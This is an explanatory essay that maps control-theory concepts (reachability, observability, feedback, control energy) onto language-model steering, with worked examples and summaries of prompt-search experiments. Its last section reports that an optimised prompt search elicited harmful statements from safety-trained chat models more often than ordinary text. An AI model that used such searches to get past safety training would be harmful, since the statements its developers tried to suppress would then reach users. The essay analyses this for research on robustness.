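# Controllability and observability from control theory as definitions of AI steerability

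## The control-theory concepts and how a language model is fitted to them

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies systems that change over time and can be influenced from outside, such as aircraft, chemical reactors and power grids. It has exact definitions of what an operator can make such a system do, what the operator can learn about its internal state from measurements, and what still holds when disturbances interfere. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 identified feedback as the fundamental mechanism of self-regulating systems, to the language models behind today's chatbots.

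Work connecting control theory to AI steerability picked up in 2023. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked whether a person can bring a chatbot into any state by choosing the right prompts. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for short prompts that force a particular next word. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, used samples to estimate what a user can obtain in a conversation. All three groups wanted to make the everyday notion of steerability exact. In everyday use, a steerable model is roughly one that people can make behave as they intend. A control-theoretic definition also requires one to specify the means, the starting point, the targets and the effort allowed. Whether such a definition is useful for a language model depends on how one fits the model into the theory, and there is more than one way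 to do that.

### States, inputs and what they can reach

The *state* of a system is the information that, together with all future inputs, fixes how the system behaves from now on. For a cart on a straight track, position alone is not a state, because two carts at the same spot may be moving at different speeds. Position and velocity together are. The *control input* is whatever the person steering may choose at each step. The *readout* is the function that turns the state into the quantity somebody observes or scores, and that quantity is the *output*. The simplest system with all of these parts is linear and moves in discrete steps:

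x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a list of n numbers, u(t) is the input, and y(t) is the output. The matrix A moves the state one step forward, B determines which parts of the state the input directly affects, and C determines which parts appear in the output.

Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The two coordinates of the state can be read as the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂. At each step, A adds the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged. Let B be the column (0, 1), so that the input is a push that changes the velocity. If the state starts at (0, 0), then after two steps it is AB·u(0) + B·u(1) = (u(0), u(0) + u(1)). To reach (3, 1), the operator solves u(0) = 3 and u(0) + u(1) = 1, which gives u(1) = −2. The first input pushes the cart forward and the second brakes it, so the state moves from (0, 0) to (0, 3) and then to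 (3, 1).

The *reachable set* of a starting state contains everything that some allowed input can produce from that state. A system is *controllable* if the reachable set of every starting state contains every target in a stated set. In the classical case, the stated set is the whole state space. *Time-iteration methods for controllability* (2026), for example, requires that for any initial and final state, some input leads from the first to the second in time T.

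We can check whether a linear system is controllable without trying out inputs. Put the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in a matrix. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that its columns span all n directions of the state space. *Controllability, Observability, Realizability, and Stability of Dynamic Linear Systems* (2009) credits the engineer Rudolf Kalman with the first proof, in 1960. The list can stop at Aⁿ⁻¹B because every higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones (the Cayley-Hamilton theorem). It follows, as Lall points out in *Controllability and state transfer*, that the inputs can reach any reachable state within n steps. In the example, n is 2 and the matrix [B, AB] has the columns (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its rank is 2, so the cart can reach any position at any speed.

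If B is instead (1, 0), the input changes the position directly and leaves the velocity alone. AB is also (1, 0), so the rank of [B, AB] falls to 1, and no sequence of inputs can change the velocity. The reachable set from zero is the line on which the velocity is zero. Lall gives a more physical example in which two equal masses are joined by a spring and a damper, and the only input is the tension between them. The operator can pull the masses together or let them move apart, but cannot shift their centre of mass, because the tension is an internal force.

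The matrix A was the same in both versions of the cart. Controllability depends on A and B together, meaning the system and the way of acting on it. Similarly, the claim "this model is steerable" is incomplete unless it specifies the means of steering.

In a linear system, a single check from the zero state also covers every other starting state. Without any input, the system would drift from x(0) to Aᵗx(0) in t steps, so the inputs only have to supply the difference between that point and the target. Being able to steer every state to zero, however, does not guarantee being able to reach every state from zero. Lecture notes from Purdue University describe a system that falls to zero by itself after two steps, whatever its starting state, yet has states that no input can reach from zero. The two properties coincide when A is invertible, as it is for the cart. For a language model, what a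 prompt can achieve after one text does not show what it can achieve after another, so reachability from one start and controllability from all starts need separate experiments.

A system can also reach a target without staying there. The cart at (3, 1) still has velocity 1, so without further input it will be at (4, 1) one step later.

*Output controllability* requires only that the inputs can bring the output to any value, which is often enough because the whole state doesn't matter. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, describe it as partial control of the state. It has its own rank test, which *Optimal trajectory tracking* (2016) also traces to Kalman. The matrix [CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B] must have as many independent rows as there are outputs. Take the crippled cart with B = (1, 0) and let the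 output be the position, C = (1, 0). The matrix is the single row (1, 1), so its rank is 1, which equals the number of outputs, and the test succeeds. The operator can put the cart anywhere but cannot control its velocity. Most claims about steering language models are likewise about the output rather than the whole state. A person who wants a formal reply does not mind which formal reply comes out, or what the network's internal numbers were.

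### The price of a target

A system can pass the rank test and still need inputs too large to be practical. The standard measure of the input required is the *control energy*, the sum of the squared sizes of the inputs. The cart's two-step trip to (3, 1) has an energy of 3² + (−2)² = 13, which is the minimum because only one pair of inputs reaches that state in two steps. With three steps, the minimum falls to 7/3, using the inputs 4/3, 1/3 and −2/3. With ten steps, it falls to about 0.13. Lall proves the general rule that extra time never raises the minimum energy.

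One matrix holds the prices of all targets at once. The controllability *Gramian* over t steps is the sum

W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + Aᵗ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵗ⁻¹,

where ᵀ marks the transpose, and the least energy that takes the system from zero to a target x is xᵀW⁻¹x. For the cart over two steps W has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Inserting (3, 1) gives 18 − 6 + 1 = 13, as before. The same formula brings out how uneven the prices are. The state (1, 1) costs 1. The state (1, −1), just as far from zero, costs 5, because the cart has to get ahead and then already be rolling backwards.

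A system is stable if its state dies away when left alone. Reaching any target in a stable system takes some minimum input energy, however long the operator is willing to wait. In an unstable system, some targets take almost no energy, because after a small push the state grows towards them without further input. Stanford University's *Controllability and state transfer* (2003) gives this as the basis of highly manoeuvrable, unstable aircraft.

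### What the outputs reveal

Observability concerns whether an observer can work out a system's starting state from its inputs and outputs. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese call a starting state unobservable if, whatever the inputs, it leads to the same outputs as the zero state would. A system is *observable* if zero is its only unobservable state, and the inputs and outputs then determine the starting state uniquely.

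Suppose the operator of the cart can read its position, C = (1, 0). The first reading is x₁(0) and the second is x₁(0) + x₂(0), so the difference between them is the velocity. Only a cart that starts at (3, 1) gives the readings 3 and 4. If the operator can read only the velocity, C = (0, 1), that cart gives a reading of 1 at every step, and so does a cart that starts at (−50, 1). The readings don't depend on the position, so the operator can't recover it from them.

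The test for observability also uses rank. The system is observable if the matrix formed by stacking the rows of C, CA and so on down to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. With C = (1, 0), the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. With C = (0, 1), both rows are (0, 1), so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable. Inputs don't affect the result, because in a linear system an observer who knows them can compute their effect and subtract it.

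Observability can also depend on the timing of measurements. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of an oscillating particle whose position is sampled at regular intervals. If the interval is half the oscillation period, or a whole multiple of that, the velocity is unobservable. At any other interval, two samples are enough to determine it.

Real sensors have errors, so observability, like controllability, comes in degrees. The observability Gramian is the sum of CᵀC, AᵀCᵀCA and so on. In Lall's *Observability and state estimation*, its inverse gives the uncertainty in the best estimate of the starting state. If the cart's position sensor takes two readings, each with an independent error of variance 1, the estimate has a variance of 1 for the position and 2 for the velocity. The velocity estimate is less certain because it is the difference between two noisy readings.

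Controllability and observability are mathematically equivalent under transposition. If we replace A with Aᵀ and B with Cᵀ, the controllability matrix of the new system is the transpose of the old system's observability matrix. Transposing a matrix does not change its rank, so a system is observable exactly when the transposed system, called its *dual*, is controllable. For the cart with C = (1, 0), the columns Cᵀ = (1, 0) and AᵀCᵀ = (1, 1) span the plane, so the cart is observable, in agreement with the test above.

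A controllable system is not necessarily observable, because the duality links two different systems. For example, a cart with a push on its velocity and only a speedometer, B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 1), is fully controllable but not observable. The operator can send it anywhere but cannot tell from the readings where it started. The duality also weakens when only part of the state matters. Montanari and colleagues note that if the outputs determine some chosen function of the state, the dual system is output controllable, but the converse holds only under an extra condition.

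### Feedback and robustness

An input is *open loop* if the operator fixes it in advance, and *closed loop*, or feedback, if it responds to the measured state. The simplest feedback rule, given in Peet's *State-Space Theory* (2021), is u(t) = Kx(t), where K is a fixed matrix.

An open-loop plan with the inputs −5 and 4 brings the cart with B = (0, 1) from (3, 1) to a standstill at zero. The feedback rule u = −x₁ − 2x₂ produces the same inputs if nothing disturbs the cart. But if a gust of wind adds 1 to the velocity during the first step, the cart reaches (4, −3) instead of (4, −4). The open-loop plan still applies the input 4, which takes the cart to (1, 1), and from there it drifts one unit further away at every step. The feedback rule computes each input from the actual state, so it applies 2 and then 1, and the cart comes to a standstill at zero one step late.

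A property is *robust* if it holds for every disturbance in a stated set. If a new gust of size at most 1 strikes at every step, this feedback rule cannot hold the cart exactly at zero, but from the second step on it always keeps the position within 1 of zero and the velocity within 2. Inputs fixed in advance cannot guarantee this. Feedback helps when something happens that the plan did not foresee. It does not enlarge the reachable set of an undisturbed system, because the operator could have planned the same inputs in advance. The rule for the cart needs both position and velocity. Observability therefore matters in practice, because an operator with a broken sensor has to reconstruct the missing value from the remaining readings.

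### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Bhargava and colleagues give vocabulary sizes of 30,000 tokens for the Llama family and 65,536 for the Falcon family. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how far the choice may stray from the most probable token. At temperature zero, called greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token.

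A *prompt* is text that a person supplies to influence the model's output. The model computes its probabilities from the whole sequence so far, called the context, which includes the prompt, any hidden instructions from the developer, and the model's own earlier output. The context has a maximum length.

The model turns each token in the context into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an update to the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. The resulting running sum, carried from the first layer to the last, is called the *residual stream*. Within each layer, a component called self-attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions. After the last layer, a map turns the vector at the last position into the scores for the next token.

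The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can read and change them while it runs. *Activation steering* means changing activations to alter the model's behaviour, usually by adding a fixed *steering vector* to the residual stream at some layer. This vector is often the difference between two averages, such as the average activation on formal texts minus the average on casual ones. Adding that vector is meant to make the output more formal, and subtracting it to make the output less formal.

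### Three choices of time

The definitions of reachability and controllability do not require a system to be linear, or even numerical. In the general form that Bhargava and colleagues take from the textbooks, a system consists of a set of times, a set of states, a set of inputs and a map that gives the next state, plus a readout if there is an output. A target is reachable if some input leads to it. Anything that changes step by step fits this description, including a language model. The rank tests, the Gramians and the duality do not automatically carry over, because they depend on the linear equation. An open question about a language model can therefore be stated exactly even when the only way to answer it is to try inputs.

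What counts as one step is a matter of choice. Three choices dominate the research.

| One time step is | State | Control input | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| one token | all the text so far | a token from the person steering, or none | the last few tokens |
| one dialogue turn | the conversation so far | the user's next message, or another intervention on that turn | a score of the model's reply, such as its length or formality |
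| one layer | the residual-stream vectors at that layer | a vector to add to them | the scores for the next token, or the strength of a concept |

When time is measured in tokens, the state is the text so far. Bhargava and colleagues define a step as adding one token to the end of the sequence. The model generates that token unless the person steering supplies one. The internal activations are not part of the state, since the model recomputes them from the text. Anyone who can read the entire text can therefore observe the entire state, so observability only becomes a real question when part of the text is hidden, as a developer's instructions usually are.

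When time is measured in dialogue turns, each reply is one step and the readout is a measurement of that reply. Cheng and colleagues allow any function as the readout, from a toxicity classifier to Python's string-length command. They call the model's latest reply the "state", but their equation for the next reply uses all earlier replies and inputs, so by the strict definition the state is the whole conversation, as in the table. In this dialogue view, a user who reads a reply, finds it too stiff and asks for something looser is a feedback controller who makes one correction per turn. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) discusses prompting under the heading of open-loop control, which is right for a prompt that somebody writes once and leaves alone.

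With layers as time, one run of the model is a complete trajectory, and "later" means deeper in the network. If x(l) stands for the residual stream at layer l and f for the update that the layer computes, then

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l), l) + u(l),

where u(l) is the steering vector. Of the three pictures this one is the closest to the linear equation. The states are vectors, the inputs have a size that one can square and add up, and one can ask which directions a small push excites.

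The weights, the billions of numbers set during training and left unchanged in ordinary use, are a fourth thing a person might choose. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, changes them. In the linear system, this would correspond to replacing A rather than selecting a u, so weights fit the scheme less well than prompts or steering vectors do. Treating training steps as time and the weights as the state restores the fit. Nosrati and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the answers people prefer, in these terms, with the model as the system, the human judgements as the signal, and the learning algorithm as the controller. That loop runs during training and has usually stopped by the time anyone uses the model, so it would be misleading to call the finished model "closed-loop" because of it.

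### Where the fit is poor

Bhargava and colleagues list three differences between a language model operating on tokens and textbook control systems: its states and times are discrete, its state grows, and the user and the model cannot write at the same time. Random sampling is a fourth difference. Each difference makes some part of the classical theory inapplicable, but researchers have found substitutes for most of those parts.

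**Tokens are discrete.** A token cannot be scaled the way a force can, and the effects of two prompts do not add up to the effect of both together. Control energy therefore loses its meaning, and prompt length becomes the usual measure of input size. Finding a good input becomes a search through a finite set that is too large to check exhaustively. With Falcon's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁸ prompts of exactly ten tokens. Discreteness also limits the reachable set. Prompts and replies are finite strings over a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many of them, and they can obtain only countably many scores. A formality score between 0 and 1 has uncountably many possible values. Exact controllability of a continuous score is therefore impossible for every language model, and Cheng and colleagues settle for reaching a value within a chosen margin.

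A text grows by one token at every step, whereas the cart's state always has two coordinates. Without a fixed n, there is no matrix whose rank can be compared with n, and no guarantee that n steps are enough. If tokens can only be added at the end, classical state controllability also fails, because a text that begins "Dear Sir" can never become one with a different opening. The token-level definitions therefore concern outputs. Soatto and colleagues avoid the growth by defining the state as a window with a fixed number of tokens, from which the oldest drops out whenever a new one enters. This state has a fixed size and can lose its opening, but when a text is longer than the window, their model ignores the tokens that have dropped out.

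The position of the control input can also change what prompts can reach, so a claim about reachability should specify it. Bhargava and colleagues concentrate on prompts placed before a given text, as a developer's instructions are, though their definition of a step appends tokens at the end. They call the placement largely a design decision.

**User and model write in turns.** In the linear equation, the system's own motion and the operator's input are added at every step, as Ax(t) + Bu(t). In a text, each position holds a token from either the user or the model. The user cannot steer the model's sentence while it is being generated, only wait for it to end or interrupt it. Bhargava and colleagues let the user decide at each step whether to write or to yield, which they think generally holds for someone who builds a system around a model. It need not hold for a customer who can only send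 a message and receive a finished reply. Soatto and colleagues give the bot the odd steps and the user the even ones, then merge each pair into a single step. In the merged equation, the new state depends on an old state and an input, as in the familiar form.

**Sampling is random.** The same prompt can produce different replies, so an input fixes only the probabilities of the outputs. This makes the literal definition of reachability trivial, because at any temperature above zero every token has some probability, and so every text is reachable from every prompt. Bhargava and colleagues avoid the problem with greedy decoding, which makes the model deterministic. Soatto and colleagues keep the randomness and require the target to appear with probability close to one. They also write the sampling as a noise term on top of a deterministic map, so it plays the same role as the wind in the cart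 example. The comparison is useful but not exact, because the operator of a model can control this noise through the temperature setting and has no such control over the wind.

Treating layers as time steps avoids nearly all of these differences. Within a single run, the vectors are continuous, the number of positions stays the same, the steering vector adds to the layer's own update just as Bu(t) adds to Ax(t), and no sampling takes place until the run is over. But each layer applies a different map, so there is no single A to raise to powers, and the number of steps is fixed by the number of layers. An engineer can usually take more time to reach a state with smaller inputs, whereas someone who steers at layer 20 of a 32-layer model has only twelve layers left. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

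### Writing the answer oneself

The token-level definition has a loophole. The readout returns the last few tokens of the text, and the person steering is allowed to write tokens into the text. Someone who wants the output "the bridge is safe" can type those words, and the readout will return them, so the target counts as reached. This works for every target and every model, even an untrained one with random weights, so all models would count as perfectly controllable under a definition that permits it.

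Bhargava and colleagues exclude this trivial solution by fixing when they read the output. If the prompt has k tokens, the starting text m and the target r, they read the last r tokens once the sequence is k + m + r tokens long, so the model has generated all of them. A prompt may still quote the target and ask the model to repeat it. But the model might garble a long string or refuse to reproduce an offensive one, so the result is still informative about the model. The problem hardly arises in the dialogue setting, because Cheng and colleagues apply the readout only to the model's reply.

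Activation steering has its own form of the loophole. If a person can add any vector at layer l, they can reach any target activation in one step by adding the difference between it and the activation the layer would have produced. In terms of the cart example, B is the identity matrix, so the rank test succeeds whatever the model is. At the last layer, the person can even choose a vector that makes the desired token the most probable one, which is very close to typing it. A result about activation steering is therefore informative only if it restricts the vector's size, its direction or the layer where it is added. Control energy is the natural way to express a limit on size, and it is one of the few classical measures that apply here unchanged.

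In the extreme case, someone who can set all of a model's weights can make it answer every prompt with the same sentence. That target sentence is then reachable from every starting text, but the model is useless for anything else.

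## Which next tokens a short prompt can produce

Prompting needs no access to a model's weights or activations, which makes a prompt the most widely available control input. In 2023 Bhargava and colleagues measured how much a prompt of a few tokens can change the next token a model produces. They fix a text x₀, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article, and put a prompt of up to k tokens in front of it. The model reads both and adds one token by greedy decoding. The reachable output set Rᵏ(x₀) contains every token that some prompt of at most k tokens can produce this way. Raising k can add tokens to the set but never remove them, because the shorter prompts are still allowed.

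The definition also covers targets of several tokens. In its strict form, a model is output controllable if prompts of some length can produce every finite string from every starting text. Nobody could test this on infinitely many texts and strings, and a starting text that already fills the model's context leaves no room for a prompt at all. The experiments therefore measure a weaker property, *k-ε controllability*. Take a dataset D of pairs (x₀, y), each consisting of a starting text and a target. The model is k-ε controllable with respect to D if, for a pair drawn at random from D,

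Pr[y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε.

A model is k-ε controllable if prompts of at most k tokens can reach at least a fraction 1 − ε of the targets. For example, if prompts of up to ten tokens can reach the target in 970 out of 1,000 pairs, the model is 10-0.03 controllable with respect to those pairs.

This definition averages over starting states, whereas the classical one requires success from every state. An ε of 0.03 may mean that a few targets are out of reach from every text, or that no prompt works for 3% of the texts. Any claim about ε must specify the dataset, as the claim about the cart had to specify the matrix B, because a different choice of targets can change ε a great deal even if the model stays the same. The definition also gives no assurance about texts outside D, a gap that Cheng and colleagues address with sampling guarantees. It allows nonsense as both prompt and text, which Soatto and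 colleagues exclude by restricting their theory to meaningful sentences.

Falcon has about 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts and only 65,536 possible single-token outputs, which is more than 10⁴³ prompts per output on average. If none of these prompts produces a given token, the reason must be how the model processes its input, not a shortage of prompts.

### What the search found

The experiments used three open models from 2023, Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B (the numbers are billions of weights). Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the results are not estimates for current chatbots. The starting texts came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and were 8 to 32 tokens long in the main test. For each pair of starting text and target token, a program searched for a prompt that made the model produce the target next. It first built prompts of one to three tokens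 step by step. If these failed, it improved longer prompts by repeatedly swapping tokens. The table shows how many targets it reached with prompts of at most ten tokens.

| Target | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the token that really comes next in the article | 97.16% of 5,000 pairs | 98.64% of 5,000 | 97.00% of 500 |
| one of the model's own 75 most probable next tokens | 89.39% of 1,875 | 85.49% of 1,875 | 85.71% of 750 |
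| a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | 46.43% of 616 | not tested | not tested |

Falcon-7B is thus 10-0.03 controllable on the first dataset, 10-0.11 on the second and 10-0.54 on the third. The first figure is the most quoted but the least surprising, because training had taught these models to predict text of this kind, so the true next token often ranks near the top before anyone adds a prompt. The second test is harder because only one of the 75 target tokens can come out without a prompt. With a prompt, the search obtained more than 85% of them. But the test used only 25 texts for the smaller models and ten for Falcon-40B, each with all 75 targets, so it gives little idea of how much reachability varies from one text to another.

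In the uniform sample, some of the tokens that Falcon-7B ranked as least likely became its first choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets that the search reached, tokens that were already very probable never needed a long prompt, but otherwise a token's initial rank and probability predicted the necessary prompt length poorly. If a model almost never produces a certain word in ordinary use, that is therefore no evidence that the word is hard to elicit, since a four-token prompt may be enough.

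Bhargava and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the unsolved fraction fell roughly linearly as k increased, so each additional token removed about the same share of the remaining failures. They leave open whether this pattern continues beyond the ten tokens they tried.

The search could combine any tokens, even into unreadable prompts. The 97% success rate is therefore for an optimizing program with access to the model's internals, and a person typing ordinary English may do much worse. One could measure this difference under the same definition by restricting the inputs to readable prompts and measuring ε again, but these experiments did not include that test.

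### Proving that a token is out of reach

If the search finds a prompt, the target is reachable, since anyone can run the prompt and check. But beyond the very shortest prompts, the search examines only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so a failed search doesn't show that the target is unreachable. The percentages are therefore lower limits. Of the 616 uniformly drawn targets, 286 were reachable with ten tokens, and it is unknown whether the other 330 were.

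Some of those 330 may be tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that such tokens exist because developers fix the vocabulary separately from training the model. A uniform draw from the vocabulary is as likely to pick any one of these tokens as any common one, whereas the true continuation of a Wikipedia article seldom contains them. This could account for part of the drop from 97% to 46%, but the published results do not break down the failures by how often each token occurred in training.

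Proving that a token is unreachable requires examining the weights. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022), which predates the Falcon experiments, showed that this is feasible for the last step of the computation. The output layer gives each token t the score w·h + b, where h is the final vector for the current position, and w and b are a vector and a number belonging to t. Suppose that all the b are zero and that one token's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of three others. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and greedy decoding will never choose that token, whatever h is.

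When b is nonzero, the geometry is less simple, but a token can still rank first only if some h satisfies a set of linear inequalities, one for each rival token. Standard methods can decide whether such an h exists. Grivas and colleagues tested seven language models and 143 translation models this way. They found tokens that could not rank first for any h in 13 of the translation models and in none of the language models. These tokens were mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries. The test can give much stronger evidence that a token is unreachable than a failed search does, because it covers prompts of every length and needs no assumption about the layers below. The language model results also suggest that the output layer is an unlikely explanation for the 330 failures, although the seven models were older than Falcon.

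### A bound for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues looked for a similar proof one stage earlier, in self-attention, the component through which a prompt affects the text after it. Their self-attention control theorem gives a condition under which no prompt of k tokens can make a single attention layer produce a given output.

Let the fixed text consist of m vectors x₁, …, xₘ and the prompt of k vectors u₁, …, uₖ. The layer has three matrices, called query, key and value and written Q, K and V here. To compute the output at text position i, it gives every vector z in the combined sequence the weight

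exp(xᵢQ · zK / √d),

where d is the number of entries in a key vector zK. The output is the average of all the value vectors zV under these weights. The target prescribes an exact output vector for each text position. According to the theorem, it is unreachable if at any position i

‖yᵢ⊥‖ > k·γᵢ, with γᵢ = exp(α)·σ(V)·Mᵤ / gᵢ and α = σ(Q)·σ(K)·Mᵤ·Mₓ / √d.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ‖ ‖ | the length of a vector |
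| yᵢ⊥ | the layer's output at position i without any prompt, minus the part that points along the target |
| σ(Q), σ(K), σ(V) | the largest singular value of each matrix, which is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector |
| Mᵤ, Mₓ | the greatest length allowed for a prompt vector, and the length of the longest text vector |
| gᵢ | the sum of the weights that position i gives to the m text vectors |
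| α | an upper limit on the exponent in the weight of a prompt vector, so that exp(α) is the largest weight such a vector can get |
| γᵢ | the greatest correction that one prompt vector can contribute at position i, on the scale of yᵢ⊥ |

The proof splits the output into a part from the text and a part from the prompt. Let P be the total weight of the prompt vectors at position i, p the weighted average of their value vectors, and yᵢ⁰ the output without a prompt. The output with the prompt is then

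(P·p + gᵢ·yᵢ⁰) / (P + gᵢ).

For this to equal the target, the components perpendicular to the target must cancel. The perpendicular component of P·p must therefore point opposite to that of gᵢ·yᵢ⁰ and have the same length, gᵢ‖yᵢ⊥‖. P is at most k·exp(α), because there are k prompt vectors and none has a weight above exp(α). The length of the average p is at most σ(V)·Mᵤ. When gᵢ‖yᵢ⊥‖ exceeds the product of these two limits, no prompt can make the components cancel. Dividing this condition by gᵢ gives the theorem.

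A text that already attracts a lot of weight is therefore harder to override. A larger gᵢ lowers γᵢ, so the inequality excludes more targets. This contradicts the conclusion in an appendix to the paper that a larger gᵢ may make targets easier to reach.

A two-dimensional example shows what the theorem can and cannot establish. Let Q and K be zero, so every weight is exp(0) = 1 and the layer averages its inputs. Let V be the identity matrix. The text is the single vector (1, 0), prompt vectors have length at most 0.5, and the target lies along the direction (0, 1). Then α = 0, g = 1, σ(V) = 1 and Mᵤ = 0.5, so γ = 0.5. Without a prompt, the output is (1, 0), which is at right angles to the target, so ‖y⊥‖ = 1.

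With one prompt vector, the condition becomes 1 > 0.5, which is true, so the target is out of reach. We can also check this directly. The output is the average of (1, 0) and a vector of length at most 0.5, so the output's first coordinate is at least 0.25.

With two prompt vectors, the condition becomes 1 > 1, which is false, so the theorem no longer excludes the target. The target is still unreachable, however, because the first coordinate reaches zero only if both vectors are (−0.5, 0). The output is then (0, 0), with no component along (0, 1).

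With three prompt vectors, each can be (−0.33, 0.37). Their first coordinates cancel the 1 from the text, their second coordinates add up to about 1.12, and dividing by four gives the output (0, 0.28). This is as far along the axis as three vectors can go. Ten vectors can reach (0, 0.45), but no number of them can get past 0.5, because only the prompt vectors contribute to the second coordinate and none is longer than 0.5. So no prompt of any length can reach (0, 1), but the theorem excludes it only for k = 1.

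The inequality can show that a target is unreachable, but a target it does not exclude may still be unreachable. Since k·γᵢ grows without limit, the inequality excludes no target once k is large enough. The linear growth of the bound shows only that the theorem excludes fewer targets as inputs get longer, although Nosrati and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, describe it as showing that longer inputs expand the effective reach of self-attention. In the example, adding a second vector removed the exclusion, but the zero point was the only new point the operator could reach.

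### From one layer to the whole model

The theorem concerns exact output vectors, but a token only needs the highest score to be produced, and it has the highest score throughout a region of vectors. Suppose the layer in the example feeds a choice between two tokens, and the second is chosen whenever the second coordinate is larger than the first. Two prompt vectors, both (−0.35, 0.35), give the output (0.10, 0.23), so the second token is chosen, even though two prompt vectors cannot reach any point on the (0, 1) axis except zero. Using the theorem to exclude a token would therefore require excluding every vector in its region.

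The theorem is also hard to extend beyond one layer. When the prompt comes before the text, the first attention layer passes information from the prompt to the text positions. From the second layer on, the vectors at those positions depend on the prompt, so the theorem's assumption of a fixed text no longer holds. Bhargava and colleagues list the non-linear components and the interaction of several layers as open problems. Nobody has yet connected the theorem to the experiments, which give a lower limit on which tokens a whole model can produce, while the theorem gives an upper limit on which vectors one layer can produce.

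*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) shows how much the remaining components matter. A function is *surjective* if every possible output has some input that leads to it, so its reachable set is the whole output space. The paper proves that attention alone is not generally surjective. For a substantial share of possible weight settings, no input leads to whole regions of outputs. A standard transformer layer is surjective, however, because it rescales its input to a limited length, applies attention or another continuous operation, and adds the result to the original vector. In symbols, the output is x + f(N(x)), where N is the rescaling and f is the continuous operation.

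Since N(x) has a limited length, f(N(x)) is never longer than some number L. An input x produces the target y if x = y − f(N(x)). The right-hand side has length at most ‖y‖ + L, so it maps a sufficiently large ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the required x. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so the result extends to the whole network. Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for which decoding the last layer gave a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

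The surjectivity result is consistent with the self-attention theorem because the two permit different inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab choose the vector at every position and allow it any magnitude, while Bhargava and colleagues hold the text fixed and limit the magnitude of the prompt vectors. Someone typing a prompt has even less freedom because each token stands for one fixed vector from a finite list. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply to that case. Even with a surjective network, greedy decoding cannot choose a token that the output layer never ranks first.

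### Targets longer than one token

A person who steers a model usually cares about a sentence or more, and the number of possible prompts limits which longer outputs they can get. Under greedy decoding, each prompt added to a given text yields one continuation, so prompts of up to ten tokens can yield at most about 65,536¹⁰ different continuations. There are 65,536¹¹ strings of eleven tokens, so at least 99.99% of them are out of reach for any model with this vocabulary, however well trained. Unlike the attention theorem, this limit applies to the complete model.

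Almost all of those strings, however, are gibberish rather than sentences that people might want. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for 20-token prompts that would make a chat model reproduce a given sentence word for word. They used 800 target sentences, 200 each from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful statements. They tested two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama. Unlike in the Wikitext experiments, the prompt didn't have to override any fixed text, but it had to produce the whole sentence.

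| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The search succeeded much less often on longer targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, it succeeded in 91% of cases on Vicuna and 71% on Llama 2-7B, but for targets of more than 22 tokens, it succeeded in fewer than 20% and 10%, respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest one possible reason, which is that every generated token joins the context of the next, so the prompt mainly influences the beginning of the output. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate for Llama 2-7B from 40% to 67% on the Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% on the headlines. The search also did worse on the collections to whose sentences the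 models assigned lower probabilities on average.

Model size had no consistent effect. The larger Llama was harder to steer on all four datasets, the two Vicuna models differed little, and Falcon-40B had matched Falcon-7B on true next tokens. These rates are again lower limits from a search, so a lower rate for a larger model may only mean that the search was less effective on it.

The last column matters for safety because the search obtained harmful statements more often than harmless text from any of the three other sources, even though developers had trained these chat models to avoid such statements. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the collections also differ in how natural their sentences are to the model. The training had changed how the models respond to ordinary requests, but the comparison gives no sign that training had removed the harmful targets from the reachable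 set.

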